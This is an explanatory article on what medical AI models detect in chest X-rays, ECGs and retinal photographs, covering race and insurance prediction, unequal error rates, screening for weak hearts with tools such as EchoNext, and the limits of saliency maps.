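Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels had each shade of grey, which keeps no information about where anything is. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that race could be identified from these counts alone. Gichoya's team could not identify race from the average brightness of different tissues (AUC 0.50), but an average discards most of what a full count contains. The mix of greys depends on the patient's body, the exposure and the software that processes the image, so this result doesn't show whether the signal comes from anatomy or technique.

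According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, Lotter found in a 2024 study that technical acquisition settings, such as the view position, contribute heavily to race prediction. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front. Those too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If Black patients at a hospital more often arrive through the emergency department, for example, the view will be a clue to race even without any difference in anatomy.

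How much could one such clue explain? Suppose a share p of one group has the bedside view and a share q of the other. For a yes-or-no cue, counting ties as half, the AUC is

AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2

If 60% of one group and 40% of the other were X-rayed in the same view, a model using view position alone would score 0.60. Scoring 0.97 that way would take a gap of 94 percentage points, which no ordinary hospital would have. So view position can contribute to the signal but leave most of it unexplained. Exposure and processing could also contribute.

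Gichoya and colleagues' better argument against this kind of explanation is that networks trained on images from a single make of equipment, or a single hospital site, still predicted race well. They had also argued that the Boston and Stanford hospitals took every patient's X-ray in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race", but Lotter's finding undermines that presumption.

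There is also some evidence that models use anatomy. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method for altering real X-rays to make a network more confident that the patient is Black. As its confidence rose, the ribs, shoulder blades and vertebrae stood out more. This fits the older findings on bone density, although changing the exposure can also make bones stand out.

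Finding a cue is easier than measuring how much it contributes to a model's prediction. Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues designed a framework to describe these cues in terms people can understand and measure how much each one contributes. For now, the most likely explanation is a mixture of anatomy and imaging technique, but nobody has established the proportions.

### Insurance and heart risk

Health insurance has even less to do with the body than race does, so a network that could predict a patient's insurance from an X-ray would be detecting signs of how people live or where they are treated.

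In the first attempt, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour and colleagues predicted insurance type from X-rays with an AUC of 0.70. The patient's age alone gave the same AUC. Age explains the result because networks are good at estimating it, and Americans generally become eligible for Medicare, a public programme, at 65.

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, removed that route by studying only patients under 65. They also kept only X-rays labelled as free of disease and medical devices, which left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford. Their best network distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. When they shuffled the insurance labels, the AUC fell to 0.51.

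Chen and colleagues tested whether the network could have been guessing from race, age and sex by giving those three facts to five statistical models. The best model reached 0.59. Training the network on White patients alone barely changed the Boston result (0.695). This seems to be good evidence that the network does not rely mainly on race. The evidence is weaker for age, because the statistical models had only three broad age groups, while a network may be able to estimate age to within a few years.

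Chen and colleagues suspect that poverty, stress and poor nutrition leave faint traces in the body. They argue that differences between hospitals can't explain the signal, because it was strongest in the Boston data, which came from a single hospital. But one hospital can use different machines in its emergency department, wards and outpatient clinics. The study also included both standing and bedside X-rays, a difference that Lotter had linked to race. And people under 65 mostly qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure, so some of the publicly insured group were seriously ill even though their X-rays looked normal. The result is real, but it could reflect things other than being unable to afford insurance.

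Weiss and colleagues (2024) also estimated cardiovascular risk from chest X-rays. *Detecting racial/ethnic health disparities using deep learning* used a network trained to detect atherosclerosis, the narrowing of arteries by fatty deposits, on chest X-rays, and compared its findings with the diagnosis codes in the records of patients with COVID-19 to see whose disease the records were missing. Finding missed cases could help patients who rarely see a doctor. But much of the accuracy of such scores, like that of Google's retinal score, may come from age and sex, and chest X-rays also contain clues to race and insurance, which are related to heart disease too.

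### Encoding race and using it

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to detect disease, such as pneumonia, also learns to distinguish race. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race from the numbers the frozen layers calculated. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The 2022 paper's list of experiments omits this one, though it is the most relevant to medical practice.

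In an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee and colleagues warned that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists with the same images could not tell. In the published version, they refer more cautiously to "race-specific errors". They also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, although a few lines earlier they state that the study found no new disparities. Their experiments show that networks can predict race, but not that any diagnosis depended on race.

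Researchers say that a network encodes race when race can be recovered from its internal numbers. The network uses race if changing that information would change its diagnosis. A network can encode race without using it to make a diagnosis.

Glocker and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. They looked inside disease-detection networks and found small but statistically significant differences between racial groups, even after allowing for other differences between the patients. But Sutariya and Petersen point out that these networks encoded race about as well as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. That network had never learned to diagnose anything, so diagnostic training had apparently added little. The race information was already in the X-rays and remained after processing. This makes it less likely that disease networks rely heavily on race, but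 doesn't rule it out, because their last layer could still use that information.

The amount of encoding also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease network on front-facing views only, with one image per patient, and could recover race with an AUC of just 0.64. That is a long way below 0.86, although the two tests differ in several ways. They then tried to reduce it further:

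| Preparation of the image | Race AUC at Stanford | Diagnosis AUC at Stanford | Average diagnosis gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Black out everything but the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered race encoding and hardly worsened diagnosis. The case for it is modest, since cropping made no difference to race encoding on the Boston images and slightly widened the diagnosis gap there. Blacking out the surroundings, shown in the last row of the table, removed the most race information but did not narrow the gap.

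A direct test of whether a network uses race in its diagnosis would show it the same patient with a different race and see whether the diagnosis changed, but no one can take such an X-ray. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) instead proposes having a second network generate the image as it might look if the patient belonged to another group. This test is reliable only if the generator changes nothing else that affects the diagnosis. If it also makes the heart slightly larger, a changed diagnosis might be correct. Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, note that demographic traits may be causally linked to disease, so some dependence on them may be legitimate.

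### Unequal errors

A network's errors can fall more heavily on some patients, whatever features it uses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that chest X-ray models wrongly classified people as healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. This pattern led Gichoya's team to look for a mechanism.

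The pattern can arise without race detection, though race detection is an obvious possible cause. Suppose a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in two groups, but all its scores in the second group are a little lower. The AUC is the same in both, but at a shared threshold the second group will have fewer false alarms and more missed disease. Glocker and colleagues found roughly this, with similar AUCs across races and different error rates at the common threshold. Matching the groups for age and disease shrank some of the differences.

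Their result came from a single type of network. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether it holds generally, using 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public networks. They analyzed Boston and Stanford separately and found no statistically significant difference in AUC between races in any model. But in Boston, false alarm rates differed significantly between races in 107 of the 117 models, typically by 12 per 100 healthy X-rays between the highest and lowest group. At Stanford, the rates differed significantly in 54 models, typically by 6 per 100.

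Pooling data from different hospitals can exaggerate racial gaps in a model's error rates. In the combined data, one model for detecting collapsed lung raised a false alarm on 34 of every 100 X-rays from Asian patients without the condition, compared with 11 of every 100 from Hispanic patients without it. But all the Hispanic patients were from Boston and most of the Asian patients were from Stanford, so differences between the hospitals may explain much of that gap.

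View position doesn't explain everything either. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age with the same view at the same hospital, the false-alarm rates still differed significantly in 88 models. They also tried a network whose weights were random, with only a simple final classifier trained on top, and the same pattern appeared. It is hard to blame that on a network having learned to recognise race. (Their tests could easily have missed small differences in AUC. In Boston, a typical gap had to exceed about 0.08 to stand out from chance.)

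A threshold is easier to change than a network. Setting one for each race would mean recording every patient's race and letting it affect the diagnosis, which many people would object to. Lotter avoided this by setting separate thresholds for the standing and bedside views, which reduced the difference in missed diagnoses between races.

Given this evidence, the 2021 warning seems right about individual X-rays but too pessimistic about what a hospital can detect. A radiologist looking at one X-ray can't see the patient's race and won't notice that the model tends to fail patients of that race. But a hospital that records race can count errors by group, which is how all of these studies found the differences. A careful radiologist can also catch the model's error when the disease is visible, such as a missed collapsed lung in a Black patient. The warning applies most strongly when no one reads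 the image after the model, or when a radiologist can't see what the model is predicting, such as heart risk from a chest X-ray.

Foundation models may worsen the problem. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Glocker's team compared a published foundation model for chest X-rays with a model of their own and found that the foundation model encoded race more strongly. Health Imaging's *AI shows bias based on race and sex* reports that the foundation model's ability to detect fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower in Black patients. These findings suggest a link, but results from one model can't show that the stronger encoding of race caused the lower performance.

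A 2024 study by Yang and colleagues compared many models that analyze X-rays, skin photographs and eye images. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the study's main finding was that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This is the best evidence here that encoding demographic information matters, but it is a correlation, and something else about those models could have produced both.

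Yang's team then retrained models to remove the gaps, which worked on patients like those in the training data. Lotfinia and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the corrected models were not consistently fair at other hospitals. This is probably partly because a correction fits one hospital's mix of patients, diseases and machines, and the next hospital has a different mix. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals, so reducing the encoding seems to help but doesn't guarantee fairness. Haoran Zhang, a lead author on Yang's team, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough of it. A hospital that buys a finished model can at least measure the model's errors by group on its own patients before relying on it.

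## How can an ordinary ECG reveal a weak heart?

A network that detects a weak heart is more useful to doctors than one that infers race or insurance, because they can check its answer with an echocardiogram and treat the condition. It seems odd that an ECG could reveal a weak heart, since it records the heart's electrical activity and not how far its walls move. Elias, who led the EchoNext work, told NewYork-Presbyterian that medical schools taught doctors an ECG can't show structural heart disease, meaning faults in the heart's muscle, valves or chambers.

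### From weak muscle to a changed tracing

Each heartbeat begins as an electrical wave that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. The wave's route and timing depend on the size and condition of the muscle, so damaged muscle can change the ECG. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that a narrowed valve forces the left ventricle to pump against higher pressure, while a leaking valve makes it handle extra blood. Over time, the strain changes the size of the chambers and how the wave travels through them. Cardiologists can sometimes see the results on an ECG, such as a widened main spike when the wave reaches the left ventricle late, or vague changes in the ST segment and T wave. But these signs are unreliable, because many patients with diseased hearts lack them and some people with healthy hearts have them.

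It is less clear what a network detects when a cardiologist sees none of these signs. It may be adding up many faint changes, but a high AUC doesn't show which features it used. The electrical changes may also appear before the muscle has weakened enough for an echocardiogram to show it. This is still a conjecture, and the main evidence for it comes from patients whom the network at first seemed to have flagged by mistake.

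In *Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction from Electrocardiographic Images*, Sangha, Nargesi and colleagues (2022) trained a network at Yale to detect weak hearts, defined as those with an ejection fraction below 40%. They used pictures of ECGs because many clinics keep only a printout. On new patients from the same hospital, the AUC was 0.91. It was 0.92 when the team left out ECGs with conduction disorders or with atrial fibrillation or flutter, two common rhythm disturbances. The network was therefore not simply recognising those abnormalities, although the test still included ECGs with signs of old heart attacks and other visible changes.

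The team also averaged saliency maps from the 100 positive cases with the most confident predictions. The maps highlighted leads V2 and V3, which come from electrodes on the chest in front of the heart, wherever those leads appeared on the page. Sangha and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal comes from the left ventricle. They may be right, but each map was a 10-by-10 grid stretched over the page, which is too coarse to show what part of a heartbeat mattered. These 100 patients may also have had the most obviously abnormal ECGs.

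### The Mayo Clinic network and screening

Attia, Kapa and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to identify people with an ejection fraction of 35% or below. (In a healthy heart it is usually above 50%.) On test patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, and at the chosen threshold its sensitivity was 86.3% and its specificity 85.7%. The Mayo Clinic paid for the study and has licensed the technology to Eko, a maker of digital stethoscopes, and four of the researchers may profit.

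They proposed the network as a way to screen people without symptoms, and said that 3% to 6% of the population has a weak left ventricle but no symptoms. If a clinic screened 10,000 people and 3% had a weak heart, the network would flag about 259 of the 300 cases. It would also flag 14.3% of the other 9,700 people, or about 1,387, so only about 16% of the people it flagged would have a weak heart.

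Using odds makes this calculation quicker. A flag multiplies the odds of having the condition by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 86.3/14.3, or about 6. Odds of 3 to 97 become about 18 to 97, which is again a 16% chance. The factor of 6 is the same in every clinic, as long as the network's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Share with a weak heart | Cases among 10,000 people | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
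|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 120 | 104 | 16 | 1,413 | 7% |
| 3% | 300 | 259 | 41 | 1,387 | 16% |
| 6% | 600 | 518 | 82 | 1,344 | 28% |

The first row may be the most realistic for the general public. Sangha and colleagues tested their network on a Brazilian community study in which only 30 of 2,577 participants had an ejection fraction below 40%. The 3% to 6% range probably includes people with milder weakness than the Mayo network was trained to find.

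A positive predictive value of 16% is reasonable when the next step is a painless ultrasound, but it would be unacceptable if doctors started drug treatment on the flag alone. At 3% prevalence, a clinic that scanned everybody would do about 33 echocardiograms for each weak heart it found. With the network it would do about six, but it would miss 41 people. When a disease is rare, most flags are false alarms even at a very high specificity. *CardioLoom* (2026) studied a network trained partly on written ECG reports, with a threshold meant to give a specificity of 99%. Only 4.5% of the patients it flagged for cardiac amyloidosis, an uncommon disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, had the disease.

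These calculations hold only if the network does as well among people without symptoms as it did at the Mayo Clinic. The patients there had all had an echocardiogram, presumably because a doctor already suspected something in most cases. Sangha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own training data. The Brazilian study avoids it, because participants had both tests on enrolment whether or not anyone suspected heart disease. The Yale network's AUC in that study was an encouraging 0.95, but with only 30 cases the exact figure is uncertain.

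### False alarms that came true

Some of the false alarms look less false a few years later. Patients whom the Mayo network had flagged wrongly went on to develop a weak heart at 4.1 times the rate of unflagged ones (uncertainty range 3.3 to 5.0). Sangha and colleagues found nearly the same ratio, 3.9, and published the numbers behind it:

| Yale patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or more | Flagged | Not flagged |
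|---|---|---|
| All | 2,469 | 8,197 |
| Had a later echocardiogram | 1,125 | 2,921 |
| Later fell below 40% | 264 (23.5% of those scanned again) | 199 (6.8% of those scanned again) |

Half of these patients were followed for more than 3.2 years. Most of the flags were still false alarms at the end of follow-up, since about three-quarters of the flagged patients who had another scan never had an ejection fraction below 40%.

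Some of the network's apparent errors came from the study's use of a single cut-off. Of the 2,469 flagged patients, 562 had an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%. Their hearts were mildly weak, but the study had to count the flags as errors. Other apparent errors may have come from the echocardiogram, because its measurements vary with the person making them, as Elias and Finer (2026) warn users of their public dataset in *EchoNext*. A patient recorded at 41% may really be at 38%, and a second measurement could then make them a "new" case. When Sangha and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the first ejection fraction, the ratio fell from 3.9 to 2.3, so these facts, which the doctor already had, accounted for more than half of the extra risk.

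To explain the ratio of 2.3, Sangha and colleagues suggest that the ECG may change before the echocardiogram does, which could well be true of some patients. But high blood pressure, diabetes and old heart attacks can also alter an ECG, and they make a weak heart more likely later. The adjustment did not include these conditions, so a network that detected them would give the same result without detecting any hidden weakness. Some patients may also have had a weak heart in the past, recovered with treatment and then relapsed.

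Uneven follow-up could also have inflated the ratio. Doctors ordered another echocardiogram for 46% of the flagged patients but only 36% of the others, and the flagged patients who were rescanned had slightly more scans each (2.4 against 2.1), so doctors had more chances to find a weak heart in the flagged group. Nobody knows how many of the remaining patients developed weak hearts. If none did, the 23.5% and 6.8% in the table would fall to about 11% and 2% of everyone in each group.

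To separate these explanations, researchers would have to match flagged and unflagged patients on age, ejection fraction and medical history, then scan all of them on the same schedule. For now, it seems that the network was usually wrong about how well these hearts were pumping that day, but that these patients were at higher risk. A doctor could act on that risk by repeating the echocardiogram in a year or two, even without knowing whether the network had detected the disease early.

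### EchoNext

EchoNext flags patients likely to have at least one of several heart problems: a weak left ventricle (an ejection fraction of 45% or below), a thickened heart wall, moderate or severe valve disease, a weak right ventricle, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, or fluid around the heart. Grouping these problems makes positive cases more common, which raises the positive predictive value, as in the screening table. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease* describes this advantage in an earlier network, rECHOmmend. At a threshold that caught 90% of cases, 42% of its flags were correct.

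NewYork-Presbyterian has given two figures for the size of EchoNext's training data. Its article on the *Nature* paper of July 2025 cites more than 1.2 million ECG–echocardiogram pairs, collected over 14 years, while its later announcement of FDA clearance cites over 700,000. The smaller figure may exclude patients the team set aside for testing.

The labels also mean that EchoNext partly predicts future disease. In the public part of the data, Elias and Finer count an ECG as positive if an echocardiogram shows disease within the following year, so some of those hearts may have been healthy on the day of the ECG.

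EchoNext had an AUC of 0.85 at its developers' hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 at outside ones, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who had no part in developing EchoNext, tested a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients of a Boston hospital. Its AUC for any structural disease was 0.79, compared with 0.82 on the developers' own test patients. For an ejection fraction of 45% or below, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.85, so the model detected weak hearts almost as well in a different city. It was much worse at detecting thickened heart walls, with an AUC of 0.68.

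EchoNext receives the patient's age, sex and five standard ECG measurements along with the tracing, so age could explain some of its success. In Boston, 32% of patients under 65 had structural heart disease, compared with 70% of those aged 80 or over. By a rough calculation from Otabor and colleagues' patient counts for three age bands, a program given only a patient's age band would have an AUC of about 0.66. EchoNext-Mini still had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.77 within each band, where knowing the band is no help, so it was clearly using much more than age.

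However, the probabilities it gave for individual diseases were badly wrong. On average, it gave the Boston patients a 40% chance of having a low ejection fraction, but only 16% had one. For fluid around the heart, the average estimate was 39%, but only 0.6% had it. The model made the same kind of error on the developers' own test patients, so the move to Boston didn't cause the problem. A doctor who can't see the evidence in the ECG would have little chance of noticing the error from one patient.

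The correction is simple. If a share p of the training patients had the disease, then

corrected odds = model's odds × p/(1 − p)

An output of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. For a disease that 5% of the training patients had, the corrected odds are 2/3 × 5/95, or about 0.035, which is a risk of 3.4%. This correction removed most of the error in Boston. It doesn't change how the model ranks patients for a given disease, so even uncorrected scores could help a hospital decide whom to scan first.

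The EchoNext team also tried the full model on current patients without telling their doctors. Over eight months, it analysed the ECGs of nearly 85,000 people who had never had an echocardiogram and flagged 9% of them, more than 7,500. Within a year, 55% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram that their doctors had ordered anyway. Nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram.

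NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the other flagged patients would have found about 2,000 more cases. This assumes disease was as common among them as among the patients doctors chose to scan, which seems optimistic because doctors presumably chose people with worse symptoms. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* mentions a small pilot study in which 73% of high-risk participants had unrecognised disease. This offers some support, but people who join a pilot may also differ from those doctors leave unscanned. The count of flagged patients also doesn't show how many sick people EchoNext missed among the 91% it did not flag.

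The best-known result is that 13 cardiologists scored 64% on their own and 69% when they could see EchoNext's output, while EchoNext alone scored 77%. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) and TechTarget describe a test on 3,200 ECGs, but NewYork-Presbyterian describes 3,200 reviews, half with the model's help and half without. A review is one cardiologist reading one ECG, so there may have been far fewer than 3,200 different ECGs.

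The accounts also differ on what the percentages measure. NewYork-Presbyterian presents them as sensitivity, while Medical Dialogues calls the cardiologists' figure accuracy. The difference matters because anyone can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every patient.

The cardiologists were doing something they are not trained to do, so it is unsurprising that they scored 64% to EchoNext's 77%. It is more surprising that they scored only 69% when they could see EchoNext's answers, since copying those answers would have given them about 77%. They must have rejected many correct answers, presumably because they could not see what EchoNext had based them on and so could not tell them from its mistakes.

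### The Imperial College results

On 30 August 2026, a team led by Imperial College London presented another network at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Munich. The talk's title, *Multimodal ECG–language contrastive pretraining enables detection of structural heart disease from 12-Lead ECG* (2026), refers to first training a network to match each ECG with its written report. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds*, the team used 10.6 million ECGs for this step, then trained the network on 72,475 ECGs linked to heart scans. The second step is more relevant to imperceptible signals because a written report contains mainly what the person reading the ECG noticed. The network would have to learn the link between unnoticed patterns and a weak heart mostly from the scans.

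The team tested the network on two groups of American patients. The charity, which funded the work, published the AUC and the share of cases flagged, but not how many healthy people the network flagged. That can be estimated with the bell-curve model used earlier for weak cues. The AUC gives the separation d between the sick and the healthy, and the sensitivity then shows where the threshold must lie:

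false-alarm rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − d), where d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

For the Mayo network, this formula gives a false-alarm rate of 16%, close to the actual 14.3%. The last column below shows the rates it gives for the Imperial results.

| Condition | Test patients | AUC | Cases flagged | People without the condition flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | 5,442 | 0.86 | 77% | 22% |
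| Weak left ventricle | 61,520 | 0.90 | 81% | 18% |
| Aortic stenosis | 5,442 | 0.85 | 90% | 43% |
| Aortic stenosis | 61,520 | 0.73 | 80% | 49% |

The network detects a weak left ventricle about as well as earlier networks did. Its results for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, are much less useful than the publicity suggests. The British Heart Foundation says the network found "up to 90 per cent" of patients with a common valve disease, but to do so it probably also flagged more than four in ten of the people without it. About 5% of the Boston patients in Otabor's study had aortic stenosis. In a similar group, a patient flagged with the accuracy in the table's last row would have only about an 8% chance of having it.

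The smaller test group is probably the public test set for EchoNext-Mini, since it has exactly as many patients, though the charity does not name its source. EchoNext-Mini had AUCs of 0.85 for a weak left ventricle and 0.86 for aortic stenosis, compared with 0.86 and 0.85 for Imperial's network. If the test sets are the same, learning from millions of extra ECGs and their reports improved detection very little in these patients.

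The Imperial results had not been peer reviewed when the Austrian news outlet Kosmo reported them in *KI erkennt Herzkrankheiten in nur zwei Sekunden*. Fu Siong Ng, the senior researcher, is also chief medical officer of Cardiovolt.ai, a company set up to bring the technology into hospitals, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Superhuman AI powered ECGs move a step closer to clinical use*.

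The team is now testing the network on 590 NHS patients in London and Bristol and thinks routine use could be two years away. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds* (2026) says that the network cannot diagnose or rule out either condition on its own, so high-risk patients would still need an echocardiogram. If one in twenty of these patients has aortic stenosis, the test will include about 30 cases, so its estimate of the network's sensitivity could easily be off by more than ten percentage points.

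## Is the signal really invisible, and can it be made visible?

The cardiologists who rejected many of EchoNext's correct answers might have accepted more of them if someone had shown them what to look for. Whether anyone could do that depends on why they couldn't see the signal. It may be plain but nobody has looked for it, it may be visible only after some training, or it may consist of so many faint changes in so many places that no reader could add them up. Researchers have found evidence of all three, sometimes in the same signal.

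### Measurements people already had

Researchers can test how much of a signal is hidden by comparing a simple statistical model that uses only measurements people have already defined with a neural network that uses the whole recording. If the simple model does nearly as well, the recording can't contain much useful information beyond those measurements.

Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, tried this for weak hearts, which they defined as an ejection fraction below 35%. They trained a network on ECGs from Stanford and tested it on 11,518 other Stanford patients. The hospital's software had also taken 555 measurements from each ECG, from the heart rate to the angle of the T wave in three dimensions. The team trained simpler models on all 555, and then on five that a clinician could take by hand:

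- the heart rate
- the QT interval, from the start of the main spike to the end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate
- the width of the main spike in lead V3
- the depth of its lowest point in lead V3
- the height of the T wave in lead aVR

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how much of the network's signal each simple model recovers. It uses the bell-curve model from earlier, in which the squared separations (d²) of independent cues add up:

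share = (Φ⁻¹(AUC of the simple model) / Φ⁻¹(AUC of the network))²

| Information used | AUC at Stanford | AUC at Columbia | AUC in UK Biobank | Share of the network's signal at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T wave in lead aVR | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 23% |
| Five measurements, linear model | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 48% |
| 555 measurements | 0.92 | not tested | not tested | 82% |
| Whole ECG, neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 100% |

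The T wave in lead aVR is an example of a sign that few people had looked for. It normally points down, and a shallow or upright one suggests a weak heart. Anyone can check this with a ruler, but Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians often ignore lead aVR completely. Together, the five measurements did slightly better than the usual blood test for heart failure (0.79 against 0.77) in the roughly 2,100 patients who had also had that test.

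The model that used the 555 measurements reached an AUC statistically indistinguishable from the network's, so most of what the network detects in these patients seems to lie in quantities that already have names. But that model combined the measurements through 6,350 separate cut-offs, which no cardiologist could do by eye. The main obstacle for a human reader is therefore weighing hundreds of ordinary measurements at once.

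About 6% of these hospital patients had pacemakers and 5% had a left bundle branch block, an electrical fault in the heart that is obvious on an ECG. Some of the signal was therefore already visible to humans. The figures could be quite different for patients whose ECGs a cardiologist would call normal.

Hughes and colleagues also conclude that simple models hold up better in new places, but their table only partly supports this. At Columbia, the network and the five-measurement model both lost 0.06 in AUC, and the network stayed well ahead. The claim depends on UK Biobank, where the network did badly (its AUC is 0.74 in the paper's text and 0.72 in its table). The team suspects that the ECG machines there processed the signal differently. Also, only 96 of the 34,280 participants had a weak heart. Simple measurements may well be less sensitive to that kind of technical problem, which would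 be a good reason to prefer them in some clinics. *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF* (Kawakami, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes models of this kind, developed for a web application using data on 21,471 patients at two institutions.

Measurements have recovered less of the signal for sex in retinal photographs. The Japanese team mentioned earlier, led by Yamashita, combined the shape of the optic disc, the angles and paths of the vessels, and the colours around the disc, and scored 77.9%. Later papers report this figure differently. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, call it an accuracy, while Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, call it an AUC. By the formula above, an AUC of 0.78 would be about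 17% of the signal in Google's network. An accuracy of 77.9% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.86, or about a third of the signal.

Either figure may be too high. Delavari and colleagues point out that Yamashita's team tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the 40 differed between men and women, about two would pass the usual significance test by chance.

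### Where a saliency map stops

Most attempts to explain a network begin with a saliency map. In its simplest form, the researcher calculates how much the output would change if one point of the recording changed slightly:

saliency at point i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the network's output and xᵢ is the brightness or voltage at point i. The result is one number per point. Suppose one network treats a bright optic disc as a sign that the patient is male, and another treats a dark disc as that sign. Both maps would highlight the disc and could be identical. A map also can't show whether the disc's size, colour, edge or vessels mattered, since all of them are in the same place. Google's maps for sex prediction had the same limitation.

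Dieck and colleagues trained a network to identify sex from UK Biobank retinal photographs, and it was correct 82.9% of the time. To see which areas it relied on, they covered each part of a photograph in turn with a grey square and recorded how the output changed. In 120 photographs, the area around the optic disc mattered in 80% and the centre of the macula in about half.

The map highlighted the macula, but the team could see no structural difference between men and women there. They guessed that the macula's size, shape or distance from the optic disc might be the cue, and marked both structures by hand in 15,000 photographs. Men and women overlapped heavily on all of these measurements, so the guesses were wrong.

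They had more success at the optic disc. After examining hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed a difference in the angles between the vessels branching from the disc. Yamashita's team had reached a similar conclusion by starting from known differences in the shape of the eyeball. The agreement between the two approaches is better evidence than either the map or the measurement alone.

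Dieck and colleagues also tested whether the network was detecting a faint patchwork in the light-sensitive cells of the retina. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might create such a patchwork. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so can't have it. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the team dropped the idea, which no saliency map could have ruled out.

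An explanation of one network may not apply to another. Dieck's team evened out the colours of the photographs before training their network, and found no sign of the colour difference that Yamashita's team had reported. When they compared this network with one trained on the original photographs, the predictions overlapped surprisingly little. The two networks had probably learned partly different cues for the same task.

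It is still easy to read too much into a map of which image regions matter to a network. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell sex from photographs of the retina in people with diabetic eye disease. The maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. The team hypothesised from this that women might be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. They note that the maps show which regions matter, but not which features or lesions the network uses. The macula may also differ between healthy men and women, so the pattern could have nothing to do with diabetes.

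### Teaching people to see it

A stricter test of an explanation is whether people can use it once they have been taught it. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a tutorial on the vessel angles, 50 practice photographs with answers, and 50 test photographs without them. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.56, when guessing would give 50%. The best scored about 70%. The rule was real but almost useless to most people, and ophthalmologists did no better than other participants.

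Delavari's 2023 study was more systematic. The team trained a network to predict sex from only 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, and its AUC was only 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. They then made saliency maps and altered photographs to push the network's output towards "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels and a sharper optic disc, while the disc faded in the female versions.

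The researchers treated these pictures as a source of ideas and not as an explanation. They wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches, or that the ring around the optic disc is darker in men. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and found support for nine. (The paper's results table has ten below the usual threshold. The team did not retest the tenth, how much of the macula the vessels cover.) Then they tested the nine on a third set of 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five held up:

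| Difference in men | Size of the difference in 100 photographs (d) | In 400 photographs (d) |
|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessels in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 |

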